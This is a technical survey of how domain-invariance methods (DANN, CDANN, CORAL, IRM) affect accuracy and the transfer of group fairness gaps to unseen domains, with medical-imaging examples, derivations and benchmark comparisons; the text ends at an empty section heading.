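# Invariant representation learning and the transfer of fairness: DANN, CDANN, CORAL and IRM on unseen domains

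## Domains, groups and what it means for fairness to transfer

Invariant representation learning is a family of methods for training a classifier on data from several settings, such as hospitals, so that it stays accurate in a setting that supplied no training data. Group fairness, a separate line of research in machine learning, concerns whether a classifier makes mistakes equally often for different groups, such as men and women or patients of different races. Both problems arise when someone takes a classifier that treats groups alike in one setting and uses it in another.

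*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on CheXpert, a collection of 222,792 chest X-rays from Stanford, to identify images that show no disease. A false positive in this task means that the network classifies a sick patient as healthy, which can delay treatment. On Stanford images, the false positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the same network was tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the gap was 3.2 points, with women having the higher rate. The false positive rate had risen by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women.

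Such gaps are common in the field even within the same hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that their models wrongly cleared female, Black and Hispanic patients more often than others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar problem in general-purpose models that combine images and text, with false positive rates about 20 percentage points apart between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The Stanford–Boston case shows that a classifier can pass the check where its developers trained it and still fail elsewhere.

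### Notation

Let X be the input (here an image), Y the label (1 or 0), and A the sensitive attribute, a trait such as sex or race whose values divide people into groups. D is the domain, a setting with its own data distribution. *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) treats a domain as a joint distribution P_D(X, A, Y), so two hospitals are different domains if they differ in their images, their mix of patients, how common the disease is, or any combination of these. The source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is where the model is deployed.

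The classifier has two parts. A network g turns the input X into a list of numbers Z = g(X), the representation, and a smaller classifier h turns Z into a probability that Y = 1. A threshold on that probability gives the prediction Ŷ. Because Z is the only input to h, any two sets of patients with the same distribution of Z have the same distribution of predictions. This is why methods for making predictions stable often work on Z.

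The same trait can define either the domains or the sensitive groups. In their experiments on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), Pham and colleagues used four age bands as the domains and sex as the sensitive attribute. For edema (fluid in the lungs), they used age as the sensitive attribute and created domains by rotating the images by up to 60 degrees. A method that equalizes something across domains therefore does not necessarily equalize it across groups.

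### Three criteria from one table

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) tested a pneumonia detector on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other images for each sex. Here Y = 1 means pneumonia and Ŷ = 1 means the detector flags it.

| | Pneumonia, flagged | Pneumonia, missed | No pneumonia, flagged | No pneumonia, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 205 | 45 | 55 | 195 |
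| Women | 200 | 50 | 73 | 177 |

Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ=1 | A=a), to be the same for every group a. The criterion does not depend on the true labels. The detector flags 260 of 500 men (52.0%) and 273 of 500 women (54.6%), a gap of 2.6 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), to be the same for every group a. The detector finds 205 of 250 cases in men (82.0%) and 200 of 250 in women (80.0%), a gap of 2.0 points.

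Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=a), as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rates are 22.0% for men and 29.2% for women, a gap of 7.2 points, so most of the violation comes from false positives. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Papers differ in how they combine the two rate differences into a single equalized-odds gap. Pham and colleagues add them, which gives 9.2 points here (in their theory they compare average predicted probabilities rather than thresholded decisions). *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) and *Fair Domain Generalization* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) average them, which gives 4.6. The definition in *Fair Domain Generalization* also covers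 more than two labels and groups. A reader who compares gaps across these papers without checking the convention can be off by a factor of two.

"Equal opportunity" also has more than one meaning. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann and colleagues, 2019) uses it for equal false positive rates, and Yang and colleagues use it for equal rates of whichever error does more harm to patients. In the Stanford–Boston case, the apparent disagreement comes from how the labels are coded. The positive label there is "no disease", so a false positive is a missed illness. If 1 meant disease instead, the 3.2-point gap in false positive rates would become a 3.2-point gap in true positive rates.

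The choice of criterion can decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Haupt and colleagues retrained their detector with equal numbers from each sex and label in every batch, and added a component to reduce the information about sex in the representation. The new detector found 215 cases in men and 201 in women, with 63 and 69 false alarms respectively. The gap in false positive rates fell from 7.2 points to 2.4, while the gap in true positive rates grew from 2.0 to 5.6. The detector became slightly fairer by the summed equalized-odds gap, which fell from 9.2 to 8.0, but less fair by equal opportunity.

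All three gaps are also zero for a detector that flags everybody, a point An and colleagues make about constant predictions. A fairness gap therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

### A guarantee about one distribution

Every rate above is a probability under some distribution of patients. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the label and the sensitive attribute. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) write the unfairness of a classifier with parameters θ on a distribution P as F(P, θ), and define the classifier as ε-fair *on P* if the absolute value of F(P, θ) is at most ε. This value can change with P even when θ is fixed. A fairness guarantee from source data therefore applies only to the source distribution, and extending it to another hospital requires an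 assumption about how that hospital's distribution is related to the source.

How much changes depends on the criterion and on the kind of shift. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a mild kind, in which the disease becomes more or less common within a group but sick and healthy members of that group look the same on the image as before. Formally P(Y | A) changes and P(X | Y, A) does not. True and false positive rates then stay exactly where they were, and equalized odds carries over. Demographic parity generally does not, because a group's rate of positive predictions mixes the two error rates in proportions set by the prevalence π_a of the disease in that group:

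P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = π_a · TPR_a + (1 − π_a) · FPR_a

In the table π is 0.5 for both sexes. Suppose the detector moves to a hospital where π is still 0.5 for men but 0.2 for women. The rate for men stays at 52.0%, while the rate for women becomes 0.2 × 0.800 + 0.8 × 0.292, or 39.4%. The demographic parity gap grows from 2.6 points to 12.6, although the detector and its equalized-odds gap haven't changed. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a thresholded classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of prevalences only if its predictions carry no information about the label, or if the changes in prevalence in the two groups happen to have one particular ratio.

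Equalized odds breaks when P(X | Y, A) changes between domains. An and colleagues explain this change with a hidden factor unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the make of the imaging equipment. Suppose a classifier has no gap on images from an old scanner and a gap of 20 points on images from a new one. A source hospital that takes 90% of its images on the old scanner will measure a gap of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, while a target hospital with the proportions reversed will measure 18. This arithmetic is exact only if scanner use is unrelated to sex and disease, and if no gap on one scanner offsets an opposite gap on the other. If the source hospital has no new scanner, it will measure a gap of zero and cannot detect the 20-point gap from its own data. An and colleagues reserve the name "domain shift" for this harder case, where the target contains values of the factor that are absent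 from the source.

Data from different hospitals rarely shift in only one way. Yang and colleagues tested their X-ray collections for shifts in label frequency and in the images, both overall and within demographic groups, and found statistically significant shifts of every type. Images without a finding made up 39.8% of the Boston collection and 10.0% of the Stanford one.

Fairness measurements are also subject to sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model per dataset, repeatedly drew 1,000 points from the data, and recomputed the fairness measure each time. The results varied widely, although neither the model nor the population had changed. The estimate for the detector in the table is also imprecise. Haupt and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 14.5 points for its gap in false positive rates. Some of what looks like a failure of transfer between two hospitals may therefore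 be noise in one or both measurements.

### What the developer knows about the target

In domain adaptation, the developer has unlabeled data from the target domain during training. An and colleagues work in this setting, with images and sensitive attributes from the target hospital but no diagnoses. Such data can be enough to correct a known kind of shift. For example, Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's prevalence in the target from unlabeled records, then reset the thresholds to restore demographic parity there. However, Pham and colleagues point out that the resulting model is good only for that one target.

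Domain generalization is harder than domain adaptation because the developer has data from several source domains but none from the target, and has to hope that the target will differ from the sources in much the same way as they differ from each other. Pham and colleagues imitate this by training on three age bands and testing on the fourth. The setting is realistic for medicine, where a company that sells a diagnostic tool cannot count on collecting data from every buyer first. Pham and colleagues cite a finding that most of the patient data used to train medical models in the United States comes from California, Massachusetts and New York, with almost none from the other 47 states. Most research on fairness under shift nevertheless assumes adaptation, and Lian and colleagues could list only a handful of earlier papers on fairness in domain generalization.

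### Transfer of a gap and size of a gap

Two properties are easy to run together here. A gap *transfers* if it is the same in the target domain as in the source. A classifier is *fair* in the target domain if the gap there is small. Yang and colleagues supply an identity that keeps them apart. Applied to false positive rates in the opening case, it reads:

target gap = source gap + (rise in women's rate − rise in men's rate)

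The figures from Stanford and Boston give −0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.0, which matches the measured 3.2 to within about rounding error. The gap transfers when the term in parentheses is zero, meaning that moving to the new domain changes both groups' rates by the same amount. A classifier that became 4 points worse for both groups would still transfer its gap exactly.

A classifier's fairness gap can transfer to a new domain without the classifier being fair there. If the pneumonia detector kept all its error rates in a new hospital, its summed equalized-odds gap would transfer exactly, but healthy women there would still receive about seven more false alarms per hundred than healthy men. Conversely, a classifier with a large source gap may end up fair in a new hospital because the shift happens to hurt the favored group more, but that is not transfer and can't be relied on. A usable guarantee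 requires a small gap in the source and a reason to expect it to carry over. Schumann and colleagues framed the problem this way early on, as bounding a classifier's unfairness in the target by its unfairness in the source.

Training can address the two needs separately. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), in which the developer pools the data from all source domains, ignores which domain each example came from, and chooses g and h to minimize the average prediction error L_cls. Nothing in that objective concerns groups. A fairness penalty adds a term L_fair that grows with the gap between groups in the source data:

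minimize L_cls + ω · L_fair

The weight ω controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. At ω = 0 the objective is plain ERM, and Pham and colleagues vary ω up to 10 to trace the trade-off. Ehyaei and colleagues describe a related method that minimizes the error subject to a cap ε on the gap. Thresholded predictions jump from 0 to 1 and provide no useful gradient for training, so in practice the penalty usually acts on something smoother, such as predicted probabilities or the representation. In each version the developer computes the fairness term on source data, so limiting the gap there does not guarantee a similar gap on an unseen domain.

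Invariance might help fairness transfer to unseen domains. Pham and colleagues add a further term, γ · L_inv, which penalizes differences between the source domains in the distribution of Z. Domain-adversarial training (DANN), its label-conditional version (CDANN), correlation alignment (CORAL) and invariant risk minimization (IRM) each hold some property of the representation constant across source domains, and their inventors designed them to preserve accuracy. Do they also keep the gap between groups from changing in a domain that supplied no training data? And does adding a fairness penalty make that gap small as well as stable?

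## What DANN, CDANN, CORAL and IRM each make invariant

All four methods add a penalty γ · L_inv to the prediction loss L_cls, but each penalty compares something different across domains. DANN and CORAL compare the distribution of the representation Z. CDANN compares this distribution separately for each label. IRM compares the relation between Z and the label.

DANN and CORAL were originally domain adaptation methods that penalized differences between one source domain and the target. In domain generalization, a developer has to compare the source domains to each other instead. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents versions of all four methods for several labeled source domains, as part of a software testbed called DomainBed.

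### DANN: matching P(Z) with a domain discriminator

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) starts from a theorem that, apart from terms for sampling error, bounds a classifier's error in the target domain by the sum of its error in the source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains together. To estimate the second term, a developer can train a classifier to recognize the domain and record its error rate ε on held-out examples. The estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. If Z contains no information about the domain, the second term is close to zero.

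DANN builds that idea into training. Alongside g and h, it has a third network k, the domain discriminator. This network takes Z and outputs a probability for each domain. Its loss L_dom is the average of −log(probability given to the true domain). The full problem is

minimize over g and h, maximize over k: L_cls(g, h) − λ · L_dom(g, k)

Because L_dom has a minus sign, maximizing over k makes the discriminator as accurate as possible, while minimizing over g makes it as inaccurate as possible. With a learning rate μ, the updates are

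h ← h − μ · ∂L_cls/∂h
k ← k − μλ · ∂L_dom/∂k
g ← g − μ · (∂L_cls/∂g − λ · ∂L_dom/∂g)

Apart from the minus sign inside the last bracket, this is ordinary training on two tasks at once. Ganin and colleagues produce the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between g and k, which passes Z through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. A standard optimizer can then minimize the sum L_cls + λ · L_dom. One formula in the paper subtracts the domain loss even with the layer in place, which would cancel the reversal, but the paper's update rules have the right sign. Ganin and Lempitsky's first version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplied the gradient by −λ inside the layer, so λ scaled only the domain-loss gradient that reaches g.

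### One batch through DANN

Suppose the source domains are three hospitals. DomainBed draws one minibatch from each domain, with a default size of 32 for large image networks, so a training step uses 96 images. The network g turns them into 96 vectors Z, which both h and k take as input. The classifier h outputs a probability of disease for each image, and comparing these with the diagnoses gives L_cls. The discriminator k outputs three probabilities per image, one for each hospital, and comparing these with the hospital labels gives L_dom. If k assigns every hospital a probability of one third, L_dom is log 3, or about 1.10.

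The backward pass is easiest to follow with two images and a Z that is a single number. In this example, z is −1 for the image from hospital 1 and +1 for the image from hospital 2, and k assigns hospital 2 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−uz)), with u = 1. Each image's true hospital then gets a probability of 0.73, and each image adds 0.31 to the domain loss.

For the image from hospital 2, the derivative of that loss with respect to z is −0.27, so an ordinary gradient step would raise z and make the hospital easier to recognize. The reversal layer flips the sign, so z falls, and the other image's z rises by the same amount. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the two values move from ±1 to about ±0.87. The reversal layer doesn't reverse the discriminator's own gradient, so the same batch raises u from 1 to 1.27, which makes k more sensitive to the remaining difference.

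In a real network the step changes the weights of g, and z changes only as a result. The gradient of L_cls also acts on those weights. If a feature helps identify both the disease and the hospital, one gradient strengthens it and the other weakens it, and λ determines which gradient is stronger. DomainBed searches values of λ from 0.01 to 100. After training, the developer discards k and deploys g and h.

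### Why the game minimizes a Jensen-Shannon divergence

Ganin and colleagues justified DANN by the error bound. The link to a specific distance between distributions comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof to any number of domains.

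Let p_1, …, p_C be the densities of Z in C source domains, each supplying the same number of images, and let k_m(z) be the probability that the discriminator gives to domain m. Then, in expectation,

−C · L_dom = Σ_m E_{z∼p_m}[log k_m(z)]

First hold g fixed and find the best k. At each point z the task is to maximize Σ_m p_m(z) · log k_m(z) while the k_m(z) add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes k_m(z) proportional to p_m(z), so

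k*_m(z) = p_m(z) / Σ_j p_j(z)

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that an image with representation z came from domain m. Now put k* back into the loss. Let p̄ be the average of the C densities, so that Σ_j p_j = C · p̄. Each logarithm becomes log(p_m/p̄) − log C, and the expectation of log(p_m/p̄) under p_m is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p_m ‖ p̄), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Therefore

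−L_dom = (1/C) · Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄) − log C = JSD(p_1, …, p_C) − log C

The average of the KL terms is by definition the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the C distributions, so with an optimal discriminator DANN minimizes L_cls + λ · JSD plus a constant. The JSD is never negative and is zero only when all the p_m are equal, which is marginal invariance.

Suppose Z is one yes-or-no feature, present in 80% of images at one hospital and 20% at another. The best discriminator is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.500. Guessing has a loss of log 2 = 0.693, so the divergence is 0.193, or 0.278 with logarithms to base 2. The square root of the base-2 figure, 0.53, is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. Pham and colleagues chose this distance for their fairness bounds partly because adversarial training already minimizes it.

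The argument holds only for the optimal discriminator. A weaker one has a higher loss and so understates the divergence. Suppose Z is always 0 at one hospital and is +1 or −1 with equal probability at the other. The two distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, its maximum. But the best logistic regression on Z, the kind of discriminator in the simplest version of DANN, does no better than chance. A discriminator at chance level is therefore weak evidence that the domains match. Ganin and colleagues require k to be at least as flexible as h, and DomainBed's search allows one to eight discriminator steps, which can bring k closer to its optimum.

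### CDANN: matching P(Z|Y)

The distribution of Z in a domain mixes the distributions for each label, in proportions set by how common the labels are. For a disease with prevalence π_m in hospital m,

P_m(Z) = π_m · P_m(Z|Y=1) + (1 − π_m) · P_m(Z|Y=0)

Suppose sick patients have the same distribution of Z in two hospitals, and so do healthy patients. Subtracting one hospital's equation from the other's gives

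P_1(Z) − P_2(Z) = (π_1 − π_2) · [P(Z|Y=1) − P(Z|Y=0)]

If the prevalences differ, the left side can be zero only if the bracket is zero, which means Z carries no information about the disease. Under label shift, DANN therefore penalizes a representation that separates sick from healthy patients, even if it behaves identically in both hospitals.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced IRM, give an extreme case in which half the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are. Equal distributions of Z force equal rates of positive predictions, so a classifier that is perfect on the source labels only half of the target positive. Its accuracy there is at most 60%: the 50% it labels positive, plus the 10% that really are negative. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, but its own numbers allow 60%.)

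Li and colleagues had a further reason to condition on the label. In image recognition the label usually causes the image, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, and a change of scanner or angle alters what each class looks like. They therefore aimed to make P(Z|Y) the same in every source domain. Their method has a separate domain discriminator for each label j, and only images with that label contribute to its loss. The derivation above applies within each label, so with optimal discriminators the penalty becomes

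Σ_j JSD(P_1(Z|Y=j), …, P_C(Z|Y=j))

plus a constant. It reaches its minimum exactly when label-conditional invariance holds.

A discriminator trained on a label with few examples can overfit, so Li and colleagues add another that takes images of all labels, weighted so that every label counts equally in every domain. With L labels, an image with label y in domain m gets the weight 1/(L · P_m(Y=y)). Images without a finding make up 10.0% of the Stanford X-ray collection and 39.8% of the Boston one, so they would get weights of 5.0 and 1.26, while images with a finding would get 0.56 and 0.83. After weighting, images with and without a finding each count for half of both collections, so the difference in prevalence no longer affects P(Z).

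Pham and colleagues describe a scheme with one discriminator per label and one more for each pair of label and group. Because training can become highly unstable as the number of discriminators grows, their own method instead learns mappings between the images of different domains. A simpler adversarial design has a single discriminator that receives the label together with Z. With enough capacity, it can act as a different discriminator for each label, so its penalty is also smallest when P(Z|Y) matches. Every version of the penalty requires a diagnosis for each image. These are already available in domain generalization, where all the source data have labels, but in domain adaptation the target images have none.

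### CORAL: matching covariances

CORAL has no discriminator. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrix of Z in each of two domains and penalize the difference:

L_CORAL = ‖C_1 − C_2‖² / (4d²)

Here d is the number of features in Z, C_1 and C_2 are d × d matrices, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal entries of each matrix measure how much each feature varies, and the others measure how pairs of features vary together. With several source domains, a developer can add up the penalty over all pairs of domains.

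Mapping every image to the same point would make this loss zero, so Sun and Saenko minimize it jointly with the prediction loss and choose its weight so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. When they fine-tuned a network without the penalty to recognize office objects in product photos and webcam images, the covariance distance grew to more than 100 times its value with the penalty. Training on the prediction loss alone can therefore drive the domains apart in Z.

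Two domains can have the same covariance matrix and still differ in several ways:

- **Means.** A covariance measures variation around the domain's own average. If a new scanner adds 5 to every feature, the loss doesn't change, although a fixed threshold on Z would now flag different patients. DomainBed's version removes this blind spot by matching the means as well.
- **Shape.** Let a feature be +1 or −1 with equal probability in one domain. In another, let it be 0 three quarters of the time and +2 or −2 one eighth of the time each. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. A threshold at 1.5 flags nobody in one domain and 12.5% of patients in the other.
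- **Some changes in prevalence.** If sick and healthy patients have equally spread features and their averages differ by Δ, the difference adds π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance. This term is the same at a prevalence of 10% as at 90%.

*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a later book chapter by CORAL's inventors, acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics. CORAL therefore enforces only part of the marginal invariance it is meant to achieve. It also shares DANN's problem with label shift. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.09 at Stanford's proportion of images without a finding and 0.24 at Boston's, so the penalty favors a smaller Δ even if P(Z|Y) is already the same in both places.

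### IRM: matching the best classifier

IRM puts no constraint on how often each value of Z occurs. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate IRM with pictures of cows, of which 80% show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but they take its variation as a sign that a classifier should not rely on it.

A numerical example from the same paper shows how this differs from matching distributions. A quantity Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The cause and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. From X₂ alone, the coefficient is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the weight on X₁ is 0.091 in the first and 0.048 in the second. Only the prediction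 from X₁ alone is stable, so IRM should keep X₁. A penalty on differences in P(Z) between domains would discourage keeping X₁, because its variance doubles.

Formally, let R_D(h∘g) be the average prediction loss in domain D. IRM solves

minimize over g and h: Σ_D R_D(h∘g)
subject to: for every source domain D, h has the lowest R_D of all classifiers on Z = g(X)

IRM's optimization problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. The constraints hold when no domain could lower its loss by fitting its own classifier to the shared representation.

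This amounts to a condition on P(Y|Z). For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction at Z = z is the average of Y among cases with that z, which for a 0/1 label is P(Y=1|Z=z). One classifier can be best in every domain only if this probability is the same across domains for every z that occurs in more than one of them.

IRM's condition can conflict with CDANN's. Suppose a certain z is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones in both of two hospitals. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this z has an 80% chance of being sick where the prevalence is 50%, but only a 50% chance where it is 20%. P(Y|Z) therefore differs between the hospitals even if P(Z|Y) is the same. If the prevalences are equal, label-conditional invariance implies predictive invariance, but the converse can fail. Arjovsky and colleagues consider discrete inputs whose frequencies change between domains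 while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The unchanged input, Z = X, then satisfies IRM, but they show that a penalty on P(Z|Y) rules out this representation for almost any pair of input distributions.

Solving the two-level problem directly would mean refitting a classifier for every domain at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this. Since g can absorb any change in a linear final layer, Arjovsky and colleagues treat the network's whole output f(X) as the representation and fix the final classifier to multiplication by w = 1. They then ask, for each domain, whether a slightly different w would lower the loss:

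minimize over f: Σ_D [ R_D(f) + λ · (dR_D(w·f)/dw at w=1)² ]

For a convex loss, the derivative is zero exactly when no rescaling of the output would reduce that domain's loss. In the example with X₁ and X₂, fitting X₂ alone to the pooled data gives f = 0.968 · X₂. The derivative is +0.62 in one domain and −0.62 in the other. These cancel in the pooled loss, which is why ordinary training (ERM) stops there, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.78. The rule f = X₁ has no penalty, but its total error is 30, compared with 1.9 for the fit on X₂. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower than that of the fit on X₂ only if λ exceeds about 36. This helps explain why implementations use large penalty weights. DomainBed uses a default weight of 100 and phases the penalty in, with a default setting of 500 iterations.

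Squaring a gradient estimated from few images would make random noise look like a violation of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient on two separate minibatches from the same domain and multiply the results, which gives the correct squared gradient on average.

The IRMv1 penalty is a much weaker condition than the original constraint. A network that always outputs zero has zero penalty in every domain, whatever P(Y|Z) is, and only the prediction loss rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could also have zero penalty. IRMv1 therefore aims for predictive invariance, but a zero penalty does not prove that training has achieved it.

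### Where the sensitive attribute would have to appear

Arjovsky and colleagues mention fairness once, near the end of their paper, where they suggest treating groups as the domains. This would make P(Y|Z) the same for every group, so a given z would imply the same risk for a man as for a woman. This criterion differs from equalized odds, which compares the predictions of people who share a true label. The suggestion would also replace the domain D with the group A, instead of protecting fairness across groups when D changes.

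As they stand, all four methods use only X, Y and D. Deleting the columns for sex and race from the training data would not change the classifier that each method produces. The table gives each condition as an independence statement, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and D ranges over the source domains. In the same notation, equalized odds is Ŷ ⊥ A given Y.

| Method | What the penalty matches across source domains | Labels the penalty needs | Independence statement |
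|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | Distribution of Z | D | Z ⊥ D |
| CDANN | Distribution of Z within each label | D and Y | Z ⊥ D given Y |
| CORAL | Covariance of Z (DomainBed adds the mean) | D | None; Z ⊥ D makes the penalty zero, but so do weaker conditions |
| IRM | Best classifier on Z | D and Y | Y ⊥ D given Z, for 0/1 labels and values of Z that the domains share; IRMv1 tests only part of this |

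## Accuracy on unseen domains: what benchmark comparisons found

All four methods give up some fit to the source data to gain invariance. For years it was hard to check whether this improved accuracy on new domains, because each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under identical conditions.

### The DomainBed comparison

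The first release, in July 2020, covered seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM and the four methods. PACS, for example, has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. Each domain is used in turn as the target, with the others as training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and target, and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

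Without target data, a developer can't choose settings by their accuracy on the target, so the study compared three selection rules. The first sets aside 20% of each source domain and keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on those images, which makes sense if the target resembles the sources. The second leaves out one source domain at a time, trains on the rest, and keeps the setting that does best on the omitted domains. The third uses labeled images from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an "oracle" and don't accept it as valid benchmarking, because a real developer wouldn't have those images. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent.

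| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL | DANN | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on source domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Leave one source domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| Validation on the target | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. ERM's accuracy varied by 5.1 points depending on the rule, which is more than the methods differ within any row. This version of ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and say other methods might benefit from them too.

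IRM's only large gain over ERM was on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits are red or green, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A classifier that uses shape is therefore right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that learns to use color from the first two is right only 10% of the time in the third. When validated on the target domain, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5%. When validated on the source domains, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%, so a developer without target data would have missed IRM's advantage. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points even when validated on the target.

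### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A later version of DomainBed compared 14 algorithms, and researchers still treat it as the reference point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Many new papers also copy its numbers. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with DomainBed's 2021 figures on four datasets: 68.9% for ERM, 68.5% for IRM, 70.3% for CORAL, 68.7% for DANN and 67.9% for CDANN. In those figures, CORAL has a modest lead of 1.4 points over ERM.

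New runs don't always reproduce published leads. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a reproduced accuracy of 41.6% for CORAL on Terra Incognita, compared with the published 47.6%. Its reproduction of CDANN reached 48.9%, which put CDANN ahead of CORAL, the reverse of their order in DomainBed. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), CORAL and ERM tie at 80.2% on PACS, and ERM leads 36.5% to 33.6% on Terra Incognita.

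The widest gaps appear in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which lists four-dataset averages of 59.8% for ERM, 58.1% for CORAL, and 52.2% for both IRM and DANN. In the same table, ERM with a newer type of network, a small vision transformer, averages 61.9%. Changing the network helped more than any of the three invariance methods, although the newer network did worse on Terra Incognita. By contrast, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports almost no difference between ERM (95.1%) and IRM (95.2%) when the target is the photos in PACS.

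Results outside these datasets are also mixed. *EMGBench* (2024) found that IRM and CORAL performed about as well as ordinary training (ERM) on electrical signals from muscles. But *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM was significantly better than ERM at diagnosing eye disease across datasets. Overall, CORAL usually performs about as well as ERM, and sometimes slightly better, while DANN, CDANN and IRM more often do worse.

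### When label frequencies also differ

Yeom and colleagues also tested the methods on DomainNet126-MLT, a dataset in which both the images and the label frequencies vary between domains. It contains clip art, paintings, photos and sketches of 126 classes of object. Each class has 134 to 802 photos but only 1 to 249 paintings. The test set is balanced, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The table gives percent accuracy overall, for combinations of class and domain with many training images, and for combinations with none.

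| Method | Overall | Many training images | No training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| IRM | 79.1 | 84.6 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 79.6 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| DANN | 75.2 | 80.7 | 47.7 |
| CDANN | 75.6 | 80.6 | 48.0 |

These figures almost certainly don't measure accuracy on unseen domains. Yeom and colleagues describe their overall evaluation as leaving one domain out, but they built this dataset on the protocol in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022), which trains on all the domains and tests on balanced images from the same ones. The scores fit that reading, since ERM reaches 97.1% on the version of PACS with uneven labels, compared with 85.5% when the target domain is new.

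Label shift explains only part of the ranking. It should hurt DANN and CORAL more than CDANN, which conditions on the label, but CORAL came first and CDANN did hardly better than DANN. Label shift can also hurt ERM. When Yang, Wang and Katabi trained it on digits from two sources, it reached 90.5% accuracy with balanced labels in both, and did worst when the most common digits differed between the sources. The network could then lower its loss by recognizing the source instead of the digit.

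IRM's half-point lead over ERM is weak evidence that it is more accurate. IRM's standard error is 0.0 in every column of the original table, which suggests that it was run only once. On a larger version of the dataset, with 345 classes and six domains, IRM scored 57.1%, below ERM's 58.6%.

### How many training domains IRM needs

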